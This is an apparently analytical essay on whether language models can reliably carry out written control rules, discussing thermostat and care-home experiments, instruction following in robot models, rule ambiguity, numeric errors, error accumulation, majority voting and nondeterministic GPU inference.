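In *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026) asked whether a model or a set of explicit formulas should choose the settings. They simulated loneliness among 30 care home residents over 200 days. The plant is a social model, and the actuators are policy settings. Every seven days, the controller could change the intensity of social events, the level of loneliness at which a resident qualifies for home visits, and the probability of a visit.

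In both versions, Llama 3 8B assessed the loneliest residents, and software averaged its assessments. In the first version, formulas used the averages to adjust the settings. For example, if the average priority for visits exceeded 0.75, the formulas lowered the qualifying level by 0.02 and raised the visit probability by 0.05, within set limits. In the second version, Llama received the averages and chose the new settings within the same limits.

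On a scale from 0 to 1, mean loneliness at the end was 0.607 with the formulas and 0.687 with the model's choices, a difference of 11.7%. It was 0.717 with no intervention and 0.674 with fixed settings. The free-form controller therefore did slightly worse than fixed settings, although this difference could easily be chance, since each version ran from only four random starting points.

The comparison changed several things at once, so it supports formulas over free-form control less strongly than it appears to. The formulas could move a setting by at most 0.05 at a time, while the model could choose any value in the permitted range. Zhong and colleagues believe that the cap prevented instability, but none of the five conditions applied the same cap to the model's choices, which a line of code could have done. Varying the cap between 0.03 and 0.08 made no difference to the formulas' results,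 which does little to support their explanation.

The fixed policy in the experiment kept visits at their starting level, while the formulas increased them steadily until they reached both limits, at days 134 and 176. Because visits make people less lonely in this simulation, a fixed policy with the maximum number of visits from the first day might have beaten every version tested.

It's also unclear what instructions the free-form model was given. The methods section describes its decision logic as not specified by explicit rules, but according to the discussion, the model reconstructed the formulas' thresholds from its prompt at every cycle. Under the first description, the model had a goal. Under the second, it had something close to a language policy, and the result would be more damaging because the model would have had the winning rule in English and failed to follow it.

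The four experiments used only models released before 2026, which are old by the standards of October 2026. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, Mistral 7B from 2023, GPT-4o and Llama 3 from 2024, and Qwen-3 from 2025. Current models would probably not confuse a heater with a fan, so the smallest models' failures are weak evidence of how they would perform. The failures involving the heater-saving prompt and the missing database rows may be more relevant, because they came partly from the model's input.

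### Robots that may be following the scene

Gemma-3 scored better while ignoring its instruction. Vision-language-action models can do the same on a larger scale, because they can often infer the task from the camera image.

Suppose that whenever a bottle of salad dressing and a basket appear together in training, the instruction is to put the dressing in the basket. The picture alone then determines the right movement. A model that learns to ignore the text will do as well as one that uses it, both in training and in a test on the same scenes.

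The designer wants a policy π(a | v, ℓ), which chooses the action a from the image v and the instruction ℓ. If every image comes with only one instruction, a policy p(a | v) that uses only the image can fit the data equally well. If each image comes with k equally likely instructions that require different actions, the image-only policy can be right at most 1/k of the time. A good score is therefore evidence that a policy follows instructions only if the test pairs each image with several instructions that require different actions.

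*LangForce* (2026) measured how much one standard test depends on language. It trained a robot model without any instructions and ran it on 24 tabletop tasks. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a version trained with instructions, a difference of about three percentage points. The paper takes this as a sign that standard models learn to ignore the text. But the result shows only that a model can get most of the score on this test without instructions. A model trained with instructions might still use them, and finding out would require changing the instruction given to a trained model.

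*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) altered instructions and scenes in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. When random letters replaced an instruction about the salad dressing, the robot still went for the dressing and tried to put it in the basket, with nearly the same movements. With the bottle removed, the robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. Random letters are a weak substitute for a different instruction, because a robot with no usable instruction might reasonably fall back on the usual task for that scene. A harder test would name a different object that is also on the table.

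*APT* (2026) counts how often a robot goes for the object named in the instruction, whether or not it then manages to pick it up and place it. This separates misunderstanding an instruction from failing to carry it out. The paper's own model first learns to act without language, then learns to use it. In the set of tests with the largest gap between this model and π0.5, a well-known robot model, π0.5 followed the instruction 62% of the time and the paper's model 82%, which still means it failed to follow nearly one instruction in five.

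*LA4VLA* (2026) reverses the test by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image. The instruction asks for one short movement, such as carrying an object to the left. The researchers remove the image, replace it with another or make it conflict with the text. Because the instruction specifies a direction, they can directly measure whether the predicted movement still follows it.

More recent work suggests that these models do respond to language. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) examined π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which ones affect the output. He changed the LIBERO instructions in five ways. Both models reacted most to changes in directional words, and also strongly to an empty instruction. They reacted much less to rephrasing and to the name of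 an object that wasn't there.

A robot should treat "pick up" and "grasp" alike, so insensitivity to rephrasing is partly a good sign. Insensitivity to a missing object is more worrying and is consistent with the robot closing its gripper on nothing. A strong reaction to "left" also doesn't prove that the arm then moves left. *Language2Drive* (2026), which covers driving models, agrees that the road, the car's motion and the route often predict the right manoeuvre without any words. But it cautions that a model that completes one request and fails the opposite one may have distinguished the two and been unable to carry one out.

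*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) may have the most relevant result for a language policy. It distinguishes doing the task that an instruction names from obeying an instruction about how to do it, such as a correction to the robot's movement. The paper tests this second ability on recorded situations and by intervening while the robot works, and it reports a consistent limitation, even in models designed to follow instructions better. The suspected cause is the training data, in which one instruction usually describes the task for a whole episode while the robot's actions keep changing.

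A control policy consists entirely of instructions about how to act, but a system could keep the oven near 150 °C without using the written thresholds. An experimenter could test whether the text controls the heater by changing only the upper threshold in the prompt, from 160 to 155 °C, and checking whether the heater turns off five degrees earlier.

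## Whether a written rule has one meaning and is carried out correctly

Changing the upper threshold in the prompt from 160 to 155 °C is a fair test only if the new text prescribes one correct command for every reading. When a language policy sends a wrong command, the text may not have specified which command to send, it may have prescribed a bad one, or the model may not have followed a clear text. Rewriting an unclear sentence can fix the problem, but a model that misapplies a clear sentence may misapply the next version too. In Mistral's run with the heater-saving prompt, the instruction was bad and the model also made a mistake.

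### Gaps and conflicts in the thermostat rule

For control, a rule has one meaning if every possible input leads to exactly one command. The relay's input is a temperature reading together with the last command. An English rule can fail through a gap, where no part of it applies, or through a conflict, where two parts apply and prescribe different commands. The word "between" can cause either. Suppose the oven has cooled to exactly 140 °C with the heater off:

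| Wording | Does "between" include 140? | Command |
|---|---|---|
| On below 140, off above 160, between them keep the last command | no | none (gap) |
| On below 140, off above 160, between them keep the last command | yes | 0 |
| On at or below 140, off at or above 160, between them keep the last command | no | 1 |
| On at or below 140, off at or above 160, between them keep the last command | yes | both 1 and 0 (conflict) |

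The thermostat paper's inclusive definition of "between" helps the model only if the prompt contains it.

How often the measured temperature is exactly 140 or 160 °C depends on the sensor. At step 20 of the illustrative oven's cycle, the true temperature is 159.94 °C, which a sensor that reports whole degrees would show as 160. The heater then turns off under "off at or above 160", but under "off above 160" with an inclusive "between", it stays on for another step and the oven reaches 160.74 °C. The extra 0.8 °C is harmless here, but two controllers that each follow a defensible interpretation of the text would act differently.

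The illustrative rule avoids the problem by ending with "otherwise, keep the last command". But "otherwise" covers every remaining case, including those nobody considered. Suppose the sensor stops reporting at step 10, with the oven at 150.98 °C and the heater on. A missing reading meets neither of the rule's conditions (at or below 140 °C, or at or above 160 °C), so the rule, read literally, keeps the heater on. After another 45 steps, the oven passes 180 °C and continues toward 200 °C.

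A coded relay can have the same flaw. In most programming languages, comparing anything with the special value "not a number" gives false, so the code would also fall through to its last branch. An engineer can look this up in the programming language's definition. With a natural-language policy, the outcome depends on what the software puts into the prompt, which could be a blank, "nan", "N/A" or the previous reading again. The thermostat's prompt template uses the last available reading. If the software did exactly that, it would keep sending 150.98 and the prompt would look normal.

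A broken wire might instead produce a reading of −40 °C. Because −40 is below 140, the rule requires turning the heater on. A person at the oven would suspect the sensor, because no oven cools by 190 degrees in one step. A model might also treat the reading as a fault and output 0. That would be safer, but it would break the written rule, and the designer could not rely on the model to do it.

The controller has no last command on its first step, which is easy to overlook in testing. In a cold start, the oven is below 140 °C, so the heater turns on regardless of the last command. The missing command matters only if the controller starts inside the deadband, for example after a short power cut at 150 °C. The written rule then doesn't determine whether the heater should be on or off, and either command would pass the output check.

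An operator's edit can make a complete rule ambiguous. "Make it less sensitive" does not specify the new thresholds. Thresholds of 130 and 170 °C would roughly double the oven's 28-step cycle, while raising only the upper threshold to 170 °C would lengthen it to about 45 steps. The request could also mean waiting for two readings past a threshold before switching. If someone adds the sentence to the prompt as written, the model has to interpret it again at every step, because each prompt is independent. It might turn the heater off at 163 °C on one cycle and leave it on at 165 °C on the next, so the oven would have no fixed threshold.

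### Dijkstra's objection

Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, argued against instructing machines in ordinary language long before any machine could accept such instructions. He was answering people who found programming burdensome because computers obey even obviously mistaken instructions, and who hoped for a more sensible machine that would refuse them. Such a machine would be useful in the case of the −40 °C reading.

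Dijkstra replied that giving the machine more of the work doesn't necessarily leave less for the person, because communicating across an interface is itself work, and a badly chosen interface can increase the work on both sides. He valued formal notation because a text in it has to satisfy only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. He wrote that the "naturalness" of ordinary language amounts to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

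His most relevant point for a controller is that high-level programming languages were an improvement because many silly mistakes now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer. If a programmer forgets to give the last command a starting value, in many languages the program stops and reports the error. With the same omission in a prompt, the model still outputs 0 or 1 and the oven keeps running.

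A rule with two thresholds needs no algebra, so Dijkstra's claim that Greek mathematics stalled because it remained verbal and pictorial is less relevant here, even if it is true. He also suspected that machines programmed in native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. People have since made them, so the remaining question is how difficult they are to use.

*Natural-Language Relay Control for a SISO Thermal Plant* gives the opposite view, that ambiguity often comes from underspecification and that explicit numbers cure it. This is easy to test on the oven, because all the gaps above have a repair:

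1. If the reading is missing, below 0 or above 210, output 0.
2. If the reading is at or below 140, output 1.
3. If the reading is at or above 160, output 0.
4. If there is no last command, output 0.
5. Otherwise, output the last command.

Use the first line that applies.

The thermostat paper is right that English can be precise enough for this job, since a careful reader will find one command for every input. But the result is effectively a program. The closing sentence works like "else if" in code, and the order of the lines matters. If someone swaps lines 1 and 2, a reading of −40 turns the heater on again. Dijkstra guessed that if computers had accepted only native languages from the start, computer science would have consisted mainly of working out how to get from those languages to "a sufficiently well-defined formal system". The thermostat's designers had already done part of this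 by writing explicit thresholds.

A programming language has a published definition of what "<=" means. Engineers can test a compiler against it, and two engineers who disagree can look it up. The five lines still differ from a program because no such definition determines what a model does with "at or below". That depends on the model's trained parameters, so a new version may treat the same sentence differently although nobody has edited the text. The thermostat paper holds that a well-constructed prompt eliminates "interpretative variance", but only measurements of the model can support this claim, because it is about the model as much as the prompt.

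Writing the rule in English also lets people who don't program review it, which makes its purpose easier to check but its edge cases harder. In an earlier note that cites MIRFAC, a compiler for standard mathematical notation and plain English, Dijkstra warned that familiar words mislead a checker who understands the problem but not programming, and that this checker is probably satisfied once he recognises the problem. An oven operator would likely approve "between 140 and 160, keep the last command" without considering a reading of exactly 140. The same operator might notice that 160 °C is too hot for the load, which a programmer could easily miss.

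### Comparing a reading with a threshold

Underspecified questions can cause many of a language model's apparent errors, consistent with the thermostat paper, but models still make mistakes when those questions are removed. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed ambiguous and mislabelled questions from widely used test sets and checked each remaining error by hand. Bad questions accounted for up to 93% of the apparent errors on some test sets and none on others. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned set. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

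The oven rule requires a model to compare numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models asserting that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. It attributes this error to the way models divide text into tokens, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". Thresholds of 140 and 160 avoid this problem because they have no decimals. If an engineer changed the lower threshold to 140.9 °C, comparing it with a reading of 140.11 °C could produce the same error.

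*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports more recent measurements. Language models compared two numbers written in the same notation, as in the thermostat's case, with 100% accuracy. They were less accurate when one number was in scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" On these questions, GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 92%, with more errors when the numbers were close. Seven smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing would score 50%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from the same family as the thermostat's model, scored 55%.

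The smaller models' internal values contained the information needed to compare the two numbers. Yuchi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those values, and it picked the larger number more than 90% of the time, reaching 95% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two of the models still almost always answered with whichever number came second, apparently copying the form of the single worked example in the prompt. Evidence that a model represents the right answer internally is therefore poor evidence that it will send the heater the right command.

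This shows how a change outside the rule could break the policy, though it doesn't count against the reported thermostat run, where readings and thresholds presumably appeared as ordinary decimals. Some software automatically switches to scientific notation for very large or very small numbers, so a pressure controller might receive a reading of 1.02e5 with a threshold of 100,000 in its prompt. A conventional program would compare the two correctly because it stores both as numbers, whereas a language policy depends on how they are formatted.

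### Other wordings, other numbers

A coded rule behaves the same if a programmer renames its variables. An English rule should also behave the same when paraphrased, for example as "switch the heater off once it reaches 160" instead of "at or above 160, turn the heater off". There is little evidence on whether control rules do. The thermostat experiment reports only one wording of each rule, and Mistral failed after a change in priorities, not phrasing. Wulff found that rephrasing had little effect on two robot models, but those were a different kind of model doing a different task.

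Tests that change a problem's details but keep its structure provide indirect evidence. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey, describes a 2024 experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which changing only the numbers in a mathematics problem could lower accuracy significantly. Adding an irrelevant number lowered it by up to 65% for some models. The survey concludes that the models relied on memorised solution templates. These models are old, and word problems are harder than switching a relay, but irrelevant numbers are common in industrial data. A designer who added a timestamp, a humidity reading and a second oven's temperature to the prompt would need to test the controller again, even though the rule had not changed.

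An experimenter could easily test this directly by writing twenty versions of the five-line rule that careful readers agree are equivalent. Each version would be run on readings close to 140 and 160 °C, with both values of the last command, to count how often the answer differs between versions for the same inputs. Any difference would mean that at least one version had produced an error, because all twenty have the same correct answer.

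### A longer rule from a 1987 controller

Rules with more parts give a model more opportunities to fail. *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models* (Kanagawa, 2026) tested six models on a rule base that Kanagawa had programmed in the 1980s to adjust a PID controller's settings. The models had to carry out the written rules themselves, without generating code. The rules required them to look up values in tables, go through stages in a fixed order, stop as soon as one stage gave a confident result, and average the results when two entries tied. A model passed a case only if every intermediate value was correct.

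Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four cases. Three models passed three cases, one passed two, and Gemini Flash failed all four. Some failures are directly relevant to a thermostat. One model put 23.97% in the 25 to 30% row instead of the 20 to 25% row. Another reached a valid result and should have stopped, but continued because the output format "always asks for" a further value. In a repeat test, Gemini Flash again failed every case, and ChatGPT failed the same case as before.

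This evidence is weak because Kanagawa is an independent researcher, the paper is a preprint, and testing six models on four cases gave only 24 results. He also wrote the specification, the reference answers and the assessment himself, so a sentence that was clear to him may have been open to another reading. One model treated a threshold of 0.7 as the condition for using a table entry, when he had intended it as a condition for stopping. The model may have carried out the rule incorrectly, or the text may have been unclear.

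Kanagawa concludes that the failures come from the basic design of language models and that further cases would not change his verdict. His results undermine this, since one of the six models, Sonnet 4.6, made no errors, though four passes don't establish that it is reliable. The preprint does show, on a real control rule, that models can state the correct table entry and then act against it.

### Small errors over a long run

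If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it completes t steps without an error with probability pᵗ. At 99.9% per step, an oven controller would get through 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of a perfect run falls to s:

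H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of completing every step correctly, H is about 69 steps when each step is 99% accurate and 693 when each is 99.9% accurate. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the run ten times as long, which is why they argue that ordinary test scores understate progress.

They then measured real runs, in which each model received a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. On every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. The task required no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, which lasted longest, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

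Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs continued, so the formula overestimated performance. Sinha and colleagues traced part of the decline to the models' own mistakes. When they planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse, even in larger models. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect, and removing old turns from the prompt reduced it for the others. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect over long runs when the task was only lookup or only addition. Most of the difficulty came from updating the running total.

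By this standard, the thermostat is well designed. Each step uses a fresh prompt, and ordinary software carries forward the last command, which is a single digit. But a wrong command can still affect later steps. Suppose the oven is at 150.98 °C with the heater on, and the model wrongly answers 0. The next prompt gives the last command as 0, so the model correctly follows the rule and keeps the heater off. The heater stays off until the oven cools below 140 °C four steps later, when the rule requires it to be on.

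One error therefore makes this oven switch two extra times and leaves its heater in the wrong state for a few seconds or minutes, depending on the length of a step. The formula counts such a run as a failure because it treats any single mistake as fatal. This assumption is too strict for a thermostat, where feedback corrects isolated errors, but right for a valve that must never connect two reacting chemicals.

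In the same experiments, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably chain more than six lookups and additions in one turn without written reasoning. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Newer models can probably do more. The thermostat's one-token limit keeps the answer short and easy to check, but it also prevents written reasoning. That may not matter for a rule that needs only two comparisons and a copied digit. For a rule like Kanagawa's, a designer would have to choose between a short, fast answer and a longer, slower one that carries out the rule better.

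### Voting and shared errors

The most impressive example of a system carrying out a written rule involves a puzzle rather than a controller. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solver must move a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly.

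Each prompt contained the written strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, much as the thermostat's prompt contains the rule, the temperature and the last command. The model returned one move and the resulting position. This is good evidence that a model can carry out a clear rule for a very long time if each step is small. But the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared numbers in mixed notation with only 92% accuracy, so success at one simple task is weak evidence of success at another.

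The model was not perfect on its own. Meyerson and colleagues collected several answers for each move and accepted one only when it led every other answer by three votes. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, voting reduces the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 970,000. With p = 0.999, close to the rate measured for short answers, the error rate falls to about 1 in a billion. A heater command has only one wrong alternative, so the formula fits oven control even better than it fits the puzzle.

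The calculation fails if p is below 0.5, because voting then favours the wrong answer. This can happen even when the average p is high, because p can differ between inputs. For example, a model might be nearly perfect except at exactly 160 °C with the heater on, where it gives the wrong answer, 1, in 70% of samples. With a lead of three votes, the correct answer then wins only 7% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. Copies of a model share its training, so they tend to fail on the same input, and agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

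Meyerson and colleagues saw a mild form of this. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two independent runs never failed on the same step. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. They could reduce these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which they took as signs of confusion. The trial was too small to reveal a weakness that affected only a few steps, and tests of a safety-critical controller can miss rare inputs in the same way.

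Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly in their task. This is probably because voting works best when individual answers are usually right, and their non-reasoning models were often wrong on the harder turns, so the majority was wrong too.

Voting also conflicts with greedy decoding. If the same prompt always yields the same token, all three votes will be identical. Meyerson and colleagues used greedy decoding for the first answer and a little random sampling for the rest. They suggest paraphrasing the prompt or adding noise to it when answers share errors, and using different models, but they did not test these remedies. A thermostat could use three differently worded rules, provided that all three mean the same thing, but ambiguous wording makes that hard to ensure.

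They acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, just as one can run a relay. They wanted to measure how far a model can go, and a task with known answers is well suited to that. But an engineer choosing a controller for a real oven would need a reason not to use the program.

### People also follow written procedures

Nuclear plant operators, airline crews and chemical workers already follow procedures written in natural language, even though they sometimes misread gauges and skip lines. Their industries could not operate if a text needed a published grammar and a perfect interpreter before anyone could trust it with a dangerous process. This is the best argument for a control policy written in natural language, and Dijkstra's essay doesn't address it.

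But those industries add safeguards to the text, starting with a restricted vocabulary. In Simplified Technical English, which writers use for aircraft maintenance manuals, an approved word generally has one meaning. "Follow" means "come after", for example, so writers tell mechanics to "obey" an instruction. A designer can easily write a prompt in the same style, but the model has learned from text in which "follow" has all its usual meanings, and nothing guarantees that it will use only the approved one.

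Operators also train on the particular plant, often in a simulator, and have to qualify before they take charge. Developers can do something similar by fine-tuning a model, or training it further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of Yuchi and colleagues' smaller models on mixed notation from 57% to 92%. A general-purpose model without this training has only its general training and the instructions it is given. A new version of a model, like a new operator, has to go through the qualification tests from the start.

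Read-back is harder to copy because it depends on a second party who knows the right answer. A pilot repeats an instruction to the air traffic controller, who corrects any mistakes. For the oven, the second party would be a program containing the relay rule. A designer could have the model repeat the reading, the threshold and the line of the rule before it gives a command, although the thermostat's one-token limit prevents this. Kanagawa required such a trace, which helped him locate errors but did not stop the models from making them.

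An operator can also stop and call a supervisor when a reading makes no sense. The thermostat's model can output only 0 or 1, and neither value signals a suspect reading. A designer could add a third output for such cases, but would then have to decide what the heater should do when the model produces it.

Finally, engineers estimate how often people make particular mistakes, such as omitting a step or misreading a display, and add independent checks where the rate is too high. Error rates are the easiest of these supports to provide for a model, because engineers can run it on thousands of test prompts overnight. The thermostat paper gives no error rates beyond its reported runs. A second copy of the same model may be a less independent check than a second operator with different habits, because it may repeat the first copy's mistake.

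Another weakness of the comparison with people is that plants use written procedures mainly for start-ups, faults and maintenance, where circumstances vary and a person has time to think. Plants don't employ operators to read a thermometer every few seconds and press 0 or 1. The centrifugal governor took over that kind of work in the 1780s, and programs do it now. Success with human procedures therefore supports giving a language model occasional decisions that need judgement more than it supports letting it control the relay.

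## Whether the same reading always gives the same command, and in time

A plant operator who reads the same gauge twice may act differently the second time, or act late. A coded relay gives the same output whenever the reading and the last command are the same, and it does so within microseconds. Engineers rely on both properties when they bench-test a relay, because the results apply to the installed relay only if it behaves the same way. A language policy does not automatically have either property.

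Greedy decoding does not guarantee repeatability. It always takes the most probable token, but the probabilities can change slightly from one run to the next, even with the same model and prompt.

### How rounding can change a command

Computers store most fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because 100.8 rounds up. A language model computes an enormous number of such sums for every token, so a different order can slightly shift its final probabilities.

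The order of the additions depends on the kernels, which are small programs for operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working side by side. When a server handles many requests at once, a kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. With only a few requests, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end, which changes the order of the additions.

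A server processes requests together in batches. On a shared service, the size of a batch depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, so the same prompt sent twice can produce slightly different probabilities.

Usually this has no effect on the output, because greedy decoding depends only on which token comes first. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain when it does. They measure the model's margin between its two best tokens as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, in units called nats. The answer flips if a change in rounding shifts the margin by more than its own size, in the direction of the second token. When they ran the same model on two types of GPU in the usual 16-bit format, the median shift was 0.063 nats. For a heater command, with invented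 probabilities, this means:

| Probability of "1" | Probability of "0" | Margin (nats) | Compared with a shift of 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.03 | 3.47 | about 55 times as large |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | about 6 times as large |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.04 | smaller, so the command can flip |

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found a matching pattern in the probabilities. They ran each test 50 times on a single GPU, changing the other requests in the batch. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The variation grew with batch size but was similar for all the models and GPUs they tried.

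This follows from how a model turns its internal scores into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, a small shift d in the difference between their scores changes a probability p by about p × (1 − p) × d. A shift of 0.063 changes a probability of 0.5 by about 0.016 but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.0006. Small shifts are therefore unlikely to change a heater command to which the model assigns a high probability, whether or not the command is right.

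### A thousand identical requests

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect on the large model Qwen3-235B. The team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After a split, the answers continue from different text, so the differences accumulate. A one-token heater command would have ended long before the first split. It could still vary if two choices for that token were almost equally likely, but the figure of 80 different answers greatly overstates the problem for a thermostat.

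Thinking Machines Lab concluded that answers to the same input vary mainly because the batch size changes. A common explanation is that the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the team repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. The team wrote kernels that always add in the same order, however many requests arrive together. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

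The fix makes the model slower. On one GPU with a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The team had put little effort into optimising the fix. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a version for SGLang, a program for serving models to many users.

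### When the hardware changes

Batch-invariant kernels make a model's answers repeatable, but *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that this guarantee requires the same model, software and device. The guarantee therefore no longer holds if an engineer tests a controller on a laboratory GPU and installs it on a different type of GPU.

Cooper and colleagues compared three types of NVIDIA GPU, using greedy decoding on sets of mathematics and science questions. Without any fix, the text of the answer differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the questions in a set. The answers were long, so small chances of choosing a different token added up, just as small errors add up over many control steps.

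Their measurements imply that each token has very roughly a 0.2 to 0.5% chance of flipping between GPU types. At 0.2%, a 500-token answer has a 63% chance of differing, while a one-token answer has a 0.2% chance. A thermostat's risk may differ from this, because it depends on how close the model comes to a tie at the readings the oven actually produces. The same readings recur in every heating cycle, so a single near-tie could come up repeatedly.

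Higher numerical precision reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. An earlier fix, LayerCast, reduced disagreement between GPUs to about 0.5% of questions or less by doing the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers. Cooper and colleagues argue that no level of precision is completely safe, because near-ties exist at every scale. Reducing rounding error tenfold reduces flips about tenfold.

Their own method fixes the order of additions in the model's large multiplications so that it is the same on every GPU. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast and eliminated disagreement in all but one of twelve combinations of model and question set. In the exception, the GPUs disagreed on a single token because the leading candidates tied exactly on one GPU, while one candidate was slightly ahead on the others. They traced the disagreement to a part of the model whose kernels they had not replaced.

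With a remote service, the command can also change for reasons the engineer cannot see. Some models use only a few of their components, called experts, for each token, and Karvonen and colleagues explain that the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch. They also describe a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and systematically kept the service from outputting the most probable tokens. If a heater command has only two plausible tokens, such a fault could produce the opposite command, which would still pass a check for "0 or 1".

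They recomputed a provider's output with the same random seed, the number that fixes any random draws, and over 98% of tokens matched. An investigator who replays a logged prompt after an accident would therefore usually get the original command again. If the command differed, the investigator would have to find out whether the model had been close to a tie between tokens or the service had been running something else.

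### A local model with one request at a time

The thermostat experiment ran Llama 3 on a desktop processor. If that processor serves only the oven, every batch contains one request, which removes the largest cause of variation. The benefit comes from using a dedicated computer rather than from avoiding GPUs, since Thinking Machines Lab points out that services on ordinary processors have the same problem with batches.

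Other causes remain, such as a replacement computer with a different processor or a software update that brings different kernels. Some software searches for the fastest kernel by timing several candidates. When Cooper and colleagues repeated an identical search on the same device, it picked a different kernel for one of nine operations. With such software, even a restart could change the order of additions.

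Stored results may also affect the probabilities. Serving programs often keep the intermediate results for unchanged text, such as the thermostat's written rule, and process only the new reading. Thinking Machines Lab shows that the order of additions can depend on how a request is divided between stored and new text. The first step after a restart has nothing stored, so its probabilities could differ slightly from those of a later step with the same reading and last command.

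The prompt can change without anyone editing it. The standard template for Llama 3.2, for example, inserts the current date into the text sent to the model. Cooper and colleagues found that runs on different days could disagree by up to 37.6% where they would otherwise have matched, and they had to hold the date constant before they could measure anything else. A thermostat using this template would receive a new prompt at midnight, so its answers could differ from the previous day's even if the model's arithmetic were perfectly reproducible.

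The thermostat paper's claim of determinism is therefore plausible for the computer it used, if everything is held fixed. A test should repeat the same prompts on different days and before and after a restart.

### Repeatable, correct and robust

A repeatable command can still be wrong. If a model wrongly answers 1 every time the oven is at 160 °C with the heater on, the error is in some ways better than an occasional one, because a test under those conditions will find it. But once the controller is running, it will repeat the error in every cycle where those conditions hold.

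Robustness is a separate property. A robust controller keeps the same command when its input changes in an irrelevant way, such as a rewording of the rule or a movement of 0.1 °C in the middle of the deadband. For a relay, though, some changes of 0.1 °C should change the command. With the heater on, the correct command is 1 at 159.9 °C and 0 at 160.0 °C.

An engineer can test for all three properties by sweeping the reading from 130 to 170 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, once for each possible last command, which takes 802 prompts. If the last command was 1, the correct answer is 1 up to 159.9 °C and 0 from 160.0 °C. If it was 0, the correct answer is 1 up to 140.0 °C and 0 above. The answer should change exactly once in each sweep, at the correct reading. A single change at 161 °C would mean the model had the wrong threshold. Several changes would mean it gave wrong answers at scattered readings,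 and a different pattern on a second pass would mean its answers weren't repeatable.

The sweep should also record the model's probabilities for 1 and 0. If these shift gradually over several readings as the command changes from 1 to 0, they will be nearly equal close to the threshold. Rounding would then be most likely to change the command around the point where the oven should switch. On the illustrative oven, one late switch does little harm.

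### An argument against deterministic inference

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that language models should not be deterministic by default. A model produces a distribution over possible answers, and they argue that keeping one fixed answer per prompt hides information evaluators need. In their tests, models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the prompts were reworded, reordered or made noisy. Rare dangerous answers appeared only when the researchers collected many samples under varied conditions.

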